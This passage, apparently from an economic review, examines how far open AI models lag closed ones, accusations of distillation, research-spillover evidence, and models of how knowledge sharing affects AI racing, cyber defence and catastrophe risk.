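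Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. It combined many benchmarks into one index and, for each day, found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The average lag is six months if the open model must score higher outright. The average gap on the index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier found a lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

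*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports cybersecurity tests by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, which AISI treats as weaker evidence, it matched a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models. The tests differ, so the two results do not show that the lag has grown again.

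The most recent figures are from December 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted how many days open models took to match closed models' earlier scores. By his count, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

Public benchmarks probably understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public and private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers can tune a model to public tests but not to private ones. The post also mentions that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside hosting companies, whose versions of an open model may perform worse than the original. Epoch AI notes that closed developers don't always release their best models, which would make the true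 gap larger.

### What a lag says about absorption

The four-month lag of open developers behind the leaders depends on access to chips and the timing of releases, as well as on how open developers acquire knowledge. Because the leaders are closed, most of what their followers know did not come from deliberate disclosure. An open developer may have found the same methods itself, read about them or hired someone who knew them. The lag therefore can't be interpreted as the time outsiders need to absorb the leaders' knowledge, or converted into the fraction of the shared stock that a developer can use.

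A lag in time also differs from a gap in capability, since a short lag can mean a wide gap when the frontier moves quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives Kimi K3.1 Pro 47 points on a widely used index, against 65 for the best closed model, although Raschka puts the same model only three months behind. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* similarly distinguishes the lag in release dates from the time a particular user would need to find a substitute for a withheld model.

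An outsider without a data centre also waits longer than a rival lab does, because, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that run on a consumer graphics card take up to a year to match the frontier. Even a few months may matter. If the whole lag were the time that knowledge takes to reach an outsider, then in the market model with such a delay and five firms, a four-month lag would leave the outsider worse off for the first 20 months of a venture that excluded it, and a seven-month lag for the first 35 months (own calculation).

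None of these measurements covers the opposite flow, from open models to closed developers. A closed lab can download an open model on the day of its release and study it in private. Several of the theoretical models predict that closed leaders gain from this, but there are no data on how much.

### Training on a rival's outputs

A closed lab leaks some knowledge by selling access to its model. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a rival's model and trains its own model on the answers. The developer's model gains some of the rival's capability even though the rival keeps its weights and methods secret.

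In the most detailed accusation, *Detecting and Preventing Distillation Attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic says it traced the activity to the three companies through IP addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. @IT reports that after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were distilling American models, and hinted at sanctions and at banning American firms from using Chinese models. Developers have based their complaints on breaches of their terms of service, because it is unclear whether copyright covers a model's weights.

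Several leading Chinese labs dispute the claim, according to Tom's Hardware. When DeepSeek published its R1 model in the journal *Nature* in 2025, it denied having trained R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained text written by other AI systems, which would be a spillover that neither side chose. Nvidia's chief executive also promoted an open letter against restrictions on open models, which 235 companies signed within days. The letter responds to the proposed remedy and does not settle whether distillation took place.

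Anthropic's evidence concerns the number of questions. Outsiders can't check the logs, and even a complete record would not show how much the questions improved a model. The model's performance is only indirect evidence of that. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found Kimi K3 well below the most recent closed models at cyber tasks, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. That would make sense if closed models refuse to answer cyber questions, because the copy would have no answers to learn from. But a model from a lab that did all its own research could have the same weakness.

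Stronger defences against distillation might show more about how much followers gain from it. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the followers' lag could grow to nine months, from three to six, as American labs hide their models' reasoning and block suspicious accounts. If it did, distillation might have been saving the followers several months. But the estimate also allows for tighter chip controls, so it would be hard to tell whether those or the defences had caused the change.

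A model in which only willing sharers feed the stock leaves all this out. In Young's equations a closed lab contributes nothing, whereas the market models apply a leakage rate to every firm. The race model with a growing stock could include leakage by letting each closed lab feed the stock at a reduced rate. If that rate were half of a sharer's, each of three closed labs would learn from two others at half the full rate, which adds up to as much as each of two willing sharers learns from its one partner. In both cases capability would grow by 7.1% a period in the long run (own calculation). This is probably too high for distillation, which mostly helps a follower approach the model it copies and does little for the leader. The leader would also partly control the leakage rate, since a lab can sell less access or hide more of what its model does.

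### Knowledge gained and business lost

A rival's research can help a firm by giving it ideas and harm it by taking its customers. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the two effects for more than 700 American firms between 1981 and 2001. They measured how close two firms were in technology by comparing the fields of their patents, and how closely they competed by comparing the industries in which they sold. For example, IBM, Apple, Intel and Motorola worked on similar technology, but IBM competed mainly with Apple, and Intel with Motorola.

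For each firm, Bloom and colleagues added up other firms' research twice, weighting it once by closeness in technology and once by closeness in the market. Each sum is a version of the weighted pool that Griliches proposed. A firm's market value, patents and productivity rose when firms with similar technology did more research, but its market value fell when its competitors did more. Because firms might all do more research when a field becomes promising, the study relied on changes in federal and state tax credits, which make research cheaper for reasons unrelated to its promise.

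Knowledge spillovers had a larger effect than firms taking sales from one another. The estimated return on research was 55% for society and 21% for the firm that paid for it. The firm's return includes sales taken from competitors, which are no gain to society.

These figures are averages over firms that mostly do not compete. AI developers are close in both senses, so the firms that learn most from a disclosure are also likely to take business from the firm that made it. There are signs that open models take business. According to the RedMonk analysis, Chinese models' share of companies' usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in July 2026. OpenRouter's customers may not be typical, and price explains part of the rise. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites one developer's estimate that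 an hour of assisted coding costs about $10 on a leading American model and less than 50 cents on DeepSeek. It argues that the pressure falls mainly on sales of the models themselves, and less on the services companies sell around them.

### A contest with open and closed rules

*'Open' Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2015) provides the first data here from an experiment in which some people had to disclose their work and others did not. Boudreau and Lakhani invited 733 programmers to write software for a problem in computational biology, in a two-week contest with prizes. They divided the programmers into matched groups. In some groups, everyone could see and reuse the others' solutions during the contest, while in others solutions stayed secret until the end.

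Under open rules, fewer people took part and they put in less effort, but the average solution was better because they concentrated on the approaches that already worked best. Under closed rules, people tried a wider range of approaches and their results varied more.

The market models predict the drop in effort when research leaks, and the race model with a growing stock rules it out by holding each lab's effort fixed. If a shared stock makes research more productive, one would expect better average solutions from less effort. The narrower search matters for what should count as a contribution, because if openness leads labs to work on the same ideas, their disclosures overlap and an outsider gains less by combining them.

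The organisers imposed the rules, so the experiment does not show who would have chosen to share. It also lasted two weeks and involved individuals competing for modest prizes. A lab that expects to lose a race worth billions might respond much more strongly to having its work exposed.

### Which parameters have a number

| Parameter | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Community gain to the owner of an open model | 0.0005 of quality per downstream developer (Jamison and Yu), possibly not causal |
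| Gain to each rival from an open model | No estimate |
| Feed rate β | No estimate |
| Effect of the stock on research speed, κ | Probably positive, from the rise in activity after LLaMA (Habibi) and the programming contest, but no value |
| Absorption | No estimate, only lags between open and closed models |
| Leakage from closed developers | Counts of suspicious exchanges, but no rate |
| Rivalry cost ξ | Separated from knowledge spillovers for American firms in general, with no value for AI developers |
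| Discount factor δ | Assumed, at 0.95 in Jamison and Yu's simulation |

The most serious gap for the winner-takes-all model is the lack of data on how much rivals gain from a release, because the leader in that model compares their gain with its own gain from the community. Measuring rivals' gain would require knowing how much a particular release improved a competitor's next model, which the competitor has every reason to conceal.

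The feed rate and the effect of the stock on research speed might not need separate estimates. In the race model with a growing stock, they affect the long-run growth rate only through their product, and the only other factors are each lab's research effort and the number of labs that share. But actual progress also reflects spending on chips and staff, which has risen steeply over the same years. Isolating the effect of sharing would require a case where disclosure changed suddenly and computing power did not. The release of LLaMA comes closest, but Habibi could measure only how active researchers became afterwards, not how much faster their models improved.

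## Sharing when faster progress endangers everyone

In Stafford and Trager's model, one state's failed research hurts both states. Most of the other models treat progress as a gain for the developer that makes it and a loss only to its competitors. If every advance also raised the risk of a disaster that would hit all developers and the public, a shared stock that speeds up research would do harm that no developer bears in full. The stock may also narrow the leader's margin over its rivals, which could make the leader either less careful or more willing to wait.

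### How much time a leader can spend on caution

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2016) examined whether openness in AI is good for the world. He uses "openness" to mean publishing code, methods and ideas as promptly as possible.

Bostrom first asks whether openness speeds up progress. A rule that forced every developer to be open would reduce the profit from new ideas, so developers might do less research. They would still have some reasons to do it, because the originator of an idea has a short head start and the best researchers prefer employers who let them publish. Openness also reduces duplicated work. Bostrom concludes that there may be no general answer to whether such a rule would speed up progress. Faster progress is more likely if a single lab chooses openness at its own expense, since its rivals can still profit from secrecy.

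He worries most about the time around the arrival of advanced AI, when openness about code, science and possibly capabilities could tighten the competition. Tighter competition would make it more likely that a lab can't win the race if it uses any safety method that takes time or limits performance.

Suppose labs A and B from the race model with a growing stock are the only two labs. If neither shares, A stays two periods ahead, so it could stop for almost two periods to test a system and still be in front. If both share, A's lead after twenty periods is about a tenth of a period. A safety measure that reduced A's capability by 5% would put it behind B if both shared, but not if neither did. Part of the drop in A's lead time comes from faster progress alone. If each lab also learned from its own past work, A's lead in capability would not shrink, but both labs would be improving so fast that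 B could close it in about a third of a period (own calculation).

Bostrom also sees considerable benefits in openness. Free software spreads existing technology further, and he thinks this could make up for a slight slowdown in research, though not a large one. It may also reduce inequality, at least among people with the hardware and skill to use it. He thinks openness about safety measures and a developer's goals is plausibly good for both people alive now and future generations. Whether openness about code and science is good may depend on which group one wants to benefit, presumably because people alive now gain more from early progress and future generations lose more from a catastrophe.

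### What open models do to the profit from racing

Good open models may also weaken the motive to race. If customers can use an open model for free, a closed developer can charge only for what its own model adds. If a customer values the open model at 6 a day and the closed one at 8, the closed developer can charge up to 2. If the open model improves and the customer values it at 7, the closed developer can charge only 1, so a company that has not yet built a closed model has less reason to start.

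A developer that already has a closed model worth 8 can charge 2 more by upgrading to one worth 10, whether the open model is worth 6 or 7. Its incentive to upgrade falls only once the open model is worth more than 8. If the open model is worth 9, the old closed model earns nothing and the new one earns 1, so the upgrade brings in 1 instead of 2 (own calculation). The incentive falls similarly if the developer expects an open model to reach 9 soon.

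This reasoning takes the cost of training as given, but in the models with a shared stock of knowledge, disclosure makes research cheaper or faster. With the open model at 9, the upgrade becomes more attractive only if what the developer learns from that model saves it more than 1 per customer per day.

The argument also works better for companies than for governments. A state that had given up because it was too far behind, a hopeless laggard in Stafford and Trager's terms, may start spending again when an open release brings its researchers close to the frontier. A government may also believe that the first country to gain a large enough lead will win every later contest, and an open model does not reduce that prize.

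Even among companies, lower profits may take a long time to slow anyone down, because founders of AI companies tend to be unusually confident of success. A developer that values having the best open model, for prestige or future market share, may release its next one sooner when a rival overtakes it. The argument seems right about companies whose main reward is what they charge for access, but weak about states.

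### A head start for defenders

A shared stock can also endanger people through those who use it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a lab whose new AI system can both find and fix software security flaws. The lab can release it to everyone immediately, withhold it from everyone, or give it to defenders first and to the public after a chosen number of weeks. Giving it to defenders first creates a members-only pool that later becomes an open one.

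After the lab commits itself, a defender and an adversary work on the same flaws. The defender has to detect a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. The adversary only has to detect the flaw and write an exploit, though it can also work backwards from a shipped patch. Each step's weekly chance of success depends on the AI model in use. The adversary does one unit of damage for each week it attacks a flaw nobody has patched.

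Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play a panel of five security experts and estimate those weekly probabilities from published benchmarks; nobody has measured them. When both sides use the same model, upgrading it from OpenAI's GPT-4o to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview raises attack frequency from 0.27 to 0.34 but barely changes the defender's welfare, which goes from −13.79 to −13.22. If the defender has Mythos Preview while the adversary still has the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, welfare rises to −9.47 and attack frequency falls to 0.26.

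The estimated probabilities give a simple explanation. The next table shows the average number of weeks each side needs for one flaw if it works on nothing else and the adversary doesn't use the patch (own calculation).

| Models in use | Adversary has an exploit | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both have GPT-4o | 39 | 35 |
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 12 | 13 |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7 | 10 |
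| Defender has Mythos Preview, adversary has Opus 4.6 | 12 | 10 |

Landolt and colleagues attribute the defender's trouble to its longer list of tasks, but with GPT-4o the defender still finishes first on average. It loses that advantage because the estimated chance of writing an exploit rises more than sixfold from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, while the chances of writing and testing a patch only roughly triple. So the finding that equal access doesn't help defenders depends partly on models improving faster at attack than at defence, which may not continue.

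With a small assumed cost for each week of delay, the lab's best early-access window is 24 weeks if there are two flaws to deal with and 12 weeks if there is one. These lengths depend on that cost, which Landolt and colleagues couldn't take from data, but some period of early access was best in 80% to 95% of their simulations for each new model. They compare early access in their simulations with Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview. Mozilla reportedly used that access to fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser before the public release.

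### Who has to wait when a model stays closed

The benefit of a head start depends on the adversary being a generation behind. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* drops that assumption. In its model, well-resourced adversaries and ordinary defenders who can't get a closed model each look for a substitute, perhaps by stealing weights, distilling a hosted model or using a foreign one. Restricting the model gives adversaries the advantage exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

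The paper's baseline assumes that adversaries find a substitute at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70, which means average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After one year, 61% of adversaries and 50% of defenders would have a substitute, so immediate release would have given new access to the remaining 39% of adversaries and 50% of defenders (own calculation). A third group, opportunistic attackers, lacks the means to find substitutes and gets nearly everything it has from the release.

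The model compares four policies, counting harm, benefits to users and the loss from being unable to recall released weights. It repeats the comparison for 2,048 combinations of assumptions.

| Policy | Welfare at the baseline | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, then open weights | −1.07 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.11 | 43.6% |
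| Controlled access | −1.46 | 18.3% |
| Open weights with few restrictions | −1.96 | 6.8% |

The baseline values are illustrative, and the share of cases in which controlled access is best depends heavily on the range of assumptions, rising from 7.7% when the ranges are narrow to 32.3% when they are wide. The direction of the effects is more informative than these shares. Controlled access does well when opportunistic misuse is common and when adversaries are slow to find substitutes.

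In the same model, with the baseline rates and the 24-week window, the selected defenders have a 58% chance of getting their protection in place before the adversary finds a substitute or the window closes. Extending the window to 1.72 years, the best length at the baseline, raises that chance only to 72%, because most of the remaining risk is then that the adversary finds a substitute before the defenders are protected (own calculation).

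Releasing a model openly narrows the gap between well-resourced users and everyone else, but it also increases the total capability in circulation, so total risk can rise even as the gap narrows. Measurements of how far open models trail closed ones can't settle whether sharing is dangerous, because they don't show who uses the models or how.

### Safety knowledge as a separate stock

So far a single stock has held everything that labs disclose. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, treats safety knowledge as a stock of its own, S, which reduces danger and does not raise capability. In simplified form:

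hazard = (state risk + step risk × speed) × e^(−S)

The hazard is the monthly chance of a catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI. State risk comes from having a dangerous model in use, so it accumulates over time. Step risk comes from training a stronger model and depends on how far capability advances. Safety research increases S, which reduces both risks.

Gan's baseline follows one lab for 18 months, from the point where AI can automate coding until it outperforms top experts. The lab puts 50% of its computing power into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. The probability of catastrophe is 75%, a figure taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At the fitted rate, safety research halves the hazard about every eight months (own calculation).

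The lab in Gan's model doesn't share anything, but his functions can be used to explore what a shared stock of knowledge might do. Suppose the stock makes one or both kinds of research 50% faster (own calculation).

| What the stock speeds up | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% |
| Capability research | 84% |
| Capability and safety research | 69% |
| Safety research | 51% |

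If only capability research speeds up, the lab reaches each dangerous level with less safety knowledge. If both speed up equally, it reaches each level with the same safety knowledge as before and spends less time there, so the risk falls slightly. Sharing only safety knowledge reduces the risk by far the most. The reduction is about as large as that from the best plan Gan finds for taking computing power from customers, which cuts their services by 11.5%. All these figures depend on the assumed 75%, so the differences between them matter more than their absolute values.

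Safety research often makes models more capable too. Gan studies this spillover as one of several uncertainties facing a regulator who must decide in advance how to divide computing power. He measures the effect of the regulator's uncertainty by regret, the extra probability of catastrophe compared with what an informed regulator would achieve. In ten cases without spillover, regret is at most 0.28 percentage points, even though safety research is much more productive in some cases than in others. With spillover, regret is 5.90 points at the baseline budget, assuming that customers can use all the computing power that capability research eventually frees. When Gan varies the other assumptions, regret with spillover ranges from 7.2 to 10.7 points.

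Spillover matters so much because it lets a lab move computing power into safety research with less delay to capability and less loss to customers. The regulator could therefore have chosen more safety research, which is the right response to spillover in this model. But Gan's lab has no rivals that react to it or read its findings. In a shared stock, whatever spills over into capability would also help competitors.

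The sharing game for n labs gives a rough test of whether a lab should disclose safety knowledge anyway. Let d be the loss that each lab expects, through the shared danger, from one more unit of anyone's capability. A lab that discloses a unit of safety knowledge to a rival benefits if:

reduction in its own expected loss > spillover × (ξ + d)

Here the spillover is how much the unit raises the rival's capability. With ξ = 0.2, d = 0.1 and a safety benefit of 0.1, disclosure leaves a lab better off as long as the spillover is below a third, whatever the other labs do (own calculation). With no spillover, disclosure always leaves it better off. The chemical companies von Hippel described were in this position when they warned their competitors about hazards. The test covers only knowledge a lab already has. A lab that expects to receive its rivals' safety findings may still do less safety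 research itself.

### Smaller gaps and restraint

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms choose how fast to advance while a safety threshold rises at a fixed speed. Once the leader's capability exceeds the threshold, both firms face a disaster that would end their profits. The leader can race or let the threshold and its rival catch up, after which the firms may keep pace with the threshold together.

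The proof of the paper's main theorem shows that widening the gap between leader and follower never turns a racing leader into one that waits. A leader that waits loses profit to its follower until they are level, and a larger lead means a longer wait before joint restraint begins.

In the units of the paper's examples, a firm at full speed gains 1 unit of capability per unit of time and safety advances by 0.5. Suppose the hazard is constant at 0.75 whenever capability is above the threshold. A leader exactly at the threshold then waits if its lead is below 0.13 and races forever if its lead is larger. If the hazard were above 1, the leader would wait however large its lead. If it were below 0.5, even two firms with equal capability would go past the threshold (own calculation from the paper's formulas).

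Since a shared stock tends to close gaps, one might infer that it encourages restraint. This is only an inference, because the firms in the model do not share knowledge. A stock that speeds up research would also raise the top speed, and pacing can last only if:

hazard ≥ (top speed − safety speed) × (α − β)

α is how much a firm's own progress adds to its profit in proportional terms, and β is how much a rival's progress takes away. If sharing made both firms 10% faster, the smallest hazard that sustains pacing would rise from 0.5 to 0.6. The largest lead at which the leader still waits would fall from 0.13 to 0.07. The stock would therefore have to halve the gap just to leave the leader as willing to wait as before. If the stock also raised the safety speed from 0.5 to 0.6, the largest lead would return to about 0.14 (own calculation).

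This seems to contradict Bostrom, who expects a narrow lead to leave less room for caution. The two differ mostly in what the leader is racing for. In Bostrom's case, whoever arrives first wins a prize, and a leader that loses its lead loses the prize. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the firms earn profits throughout, so a leader that lets its rival draw level still has half of the market. It is uncertain which case describes AI better, but states that expect a decisive advantage are probably closer to Bostrom's.

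A small gap doesn't guarantee restraint in the model either. At intermediate levels of hazard, racing and pacing are both equilibria. In one of the paper's examples, if the rival will race regardless, a leader only 0.1 ahead gets 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up and 0.3448 by racing at once. In the case with a hazard of 0.75, two firms that are level stop and wait for safety only if they are less than about 0.04 above the threshold, and otherwise they race (own calculation). A shared stock that brought the follower level only after the frontier had moved well past the threshold would come too late to prevent a race.

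### When an outsider wants a slower stock

An outsider that can read a shared stock gains capability from it, but bears the danger created by everyone's progress. The earlier condition for an outsider to gain, that the leakage h exceeds (N − 1)ξ/λ, then becomes:

h > (N − 1)(ξ + d)/(λ − d)

With three labs, λ = 1 and ξ = 0.2, the threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.67 when d is 0.1. The threshold reaches 1 when d is 0.2, and at higher values of d even an outsider that absorbs everything would prefer the members to share less. With five labs, the threshold reaches 1 when d is only 0.04. Every term in the payoff is proportional to what the members gain by sharing, so an outsider below the threshold wants the stock to grow as slowly as possible (own calculation).

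The members have similar reasons to want less sharing, and danger can make a members-only pool a trap even for a small group. In the sharing game with three labs, all three are worse off with a full pool than with none once d exceeds 0.2, but if two already share, the third gains by joining as long as d is below 0.4 (own calculation). The public has even more reason to want the stock to grow more slowly, unless its share of AI's benefits makes up for the danger.

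In the linear payoff, danger is a loss like any other, which is too mild if a catastrophe would end everything. With Gan's functions, making capability research 50% faster lowers the chance of survival from 25% to 16%. A lab that would lose everything in a catastrophe should welcome this only if the speedup raises its payoff from surviving by more than about 54% (own calculation). An outsider that starts far behind and absorbs a lot might gain that much, but a leader that has stayed closed and learns little from the others probably would not.

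Slowing the growth of the shared stock makes people safer only if something useful happens in the extra time. Gan shows that if safety research produces no knowledge and some of the danger comes from models already in use, slowing capability research raises the total hazard, because the lab spends longer at each dangerous capability level. An outsider that asks the sharers to publish less about capability therefore also needs them, or somebody else, to keep producing safety knowledge.
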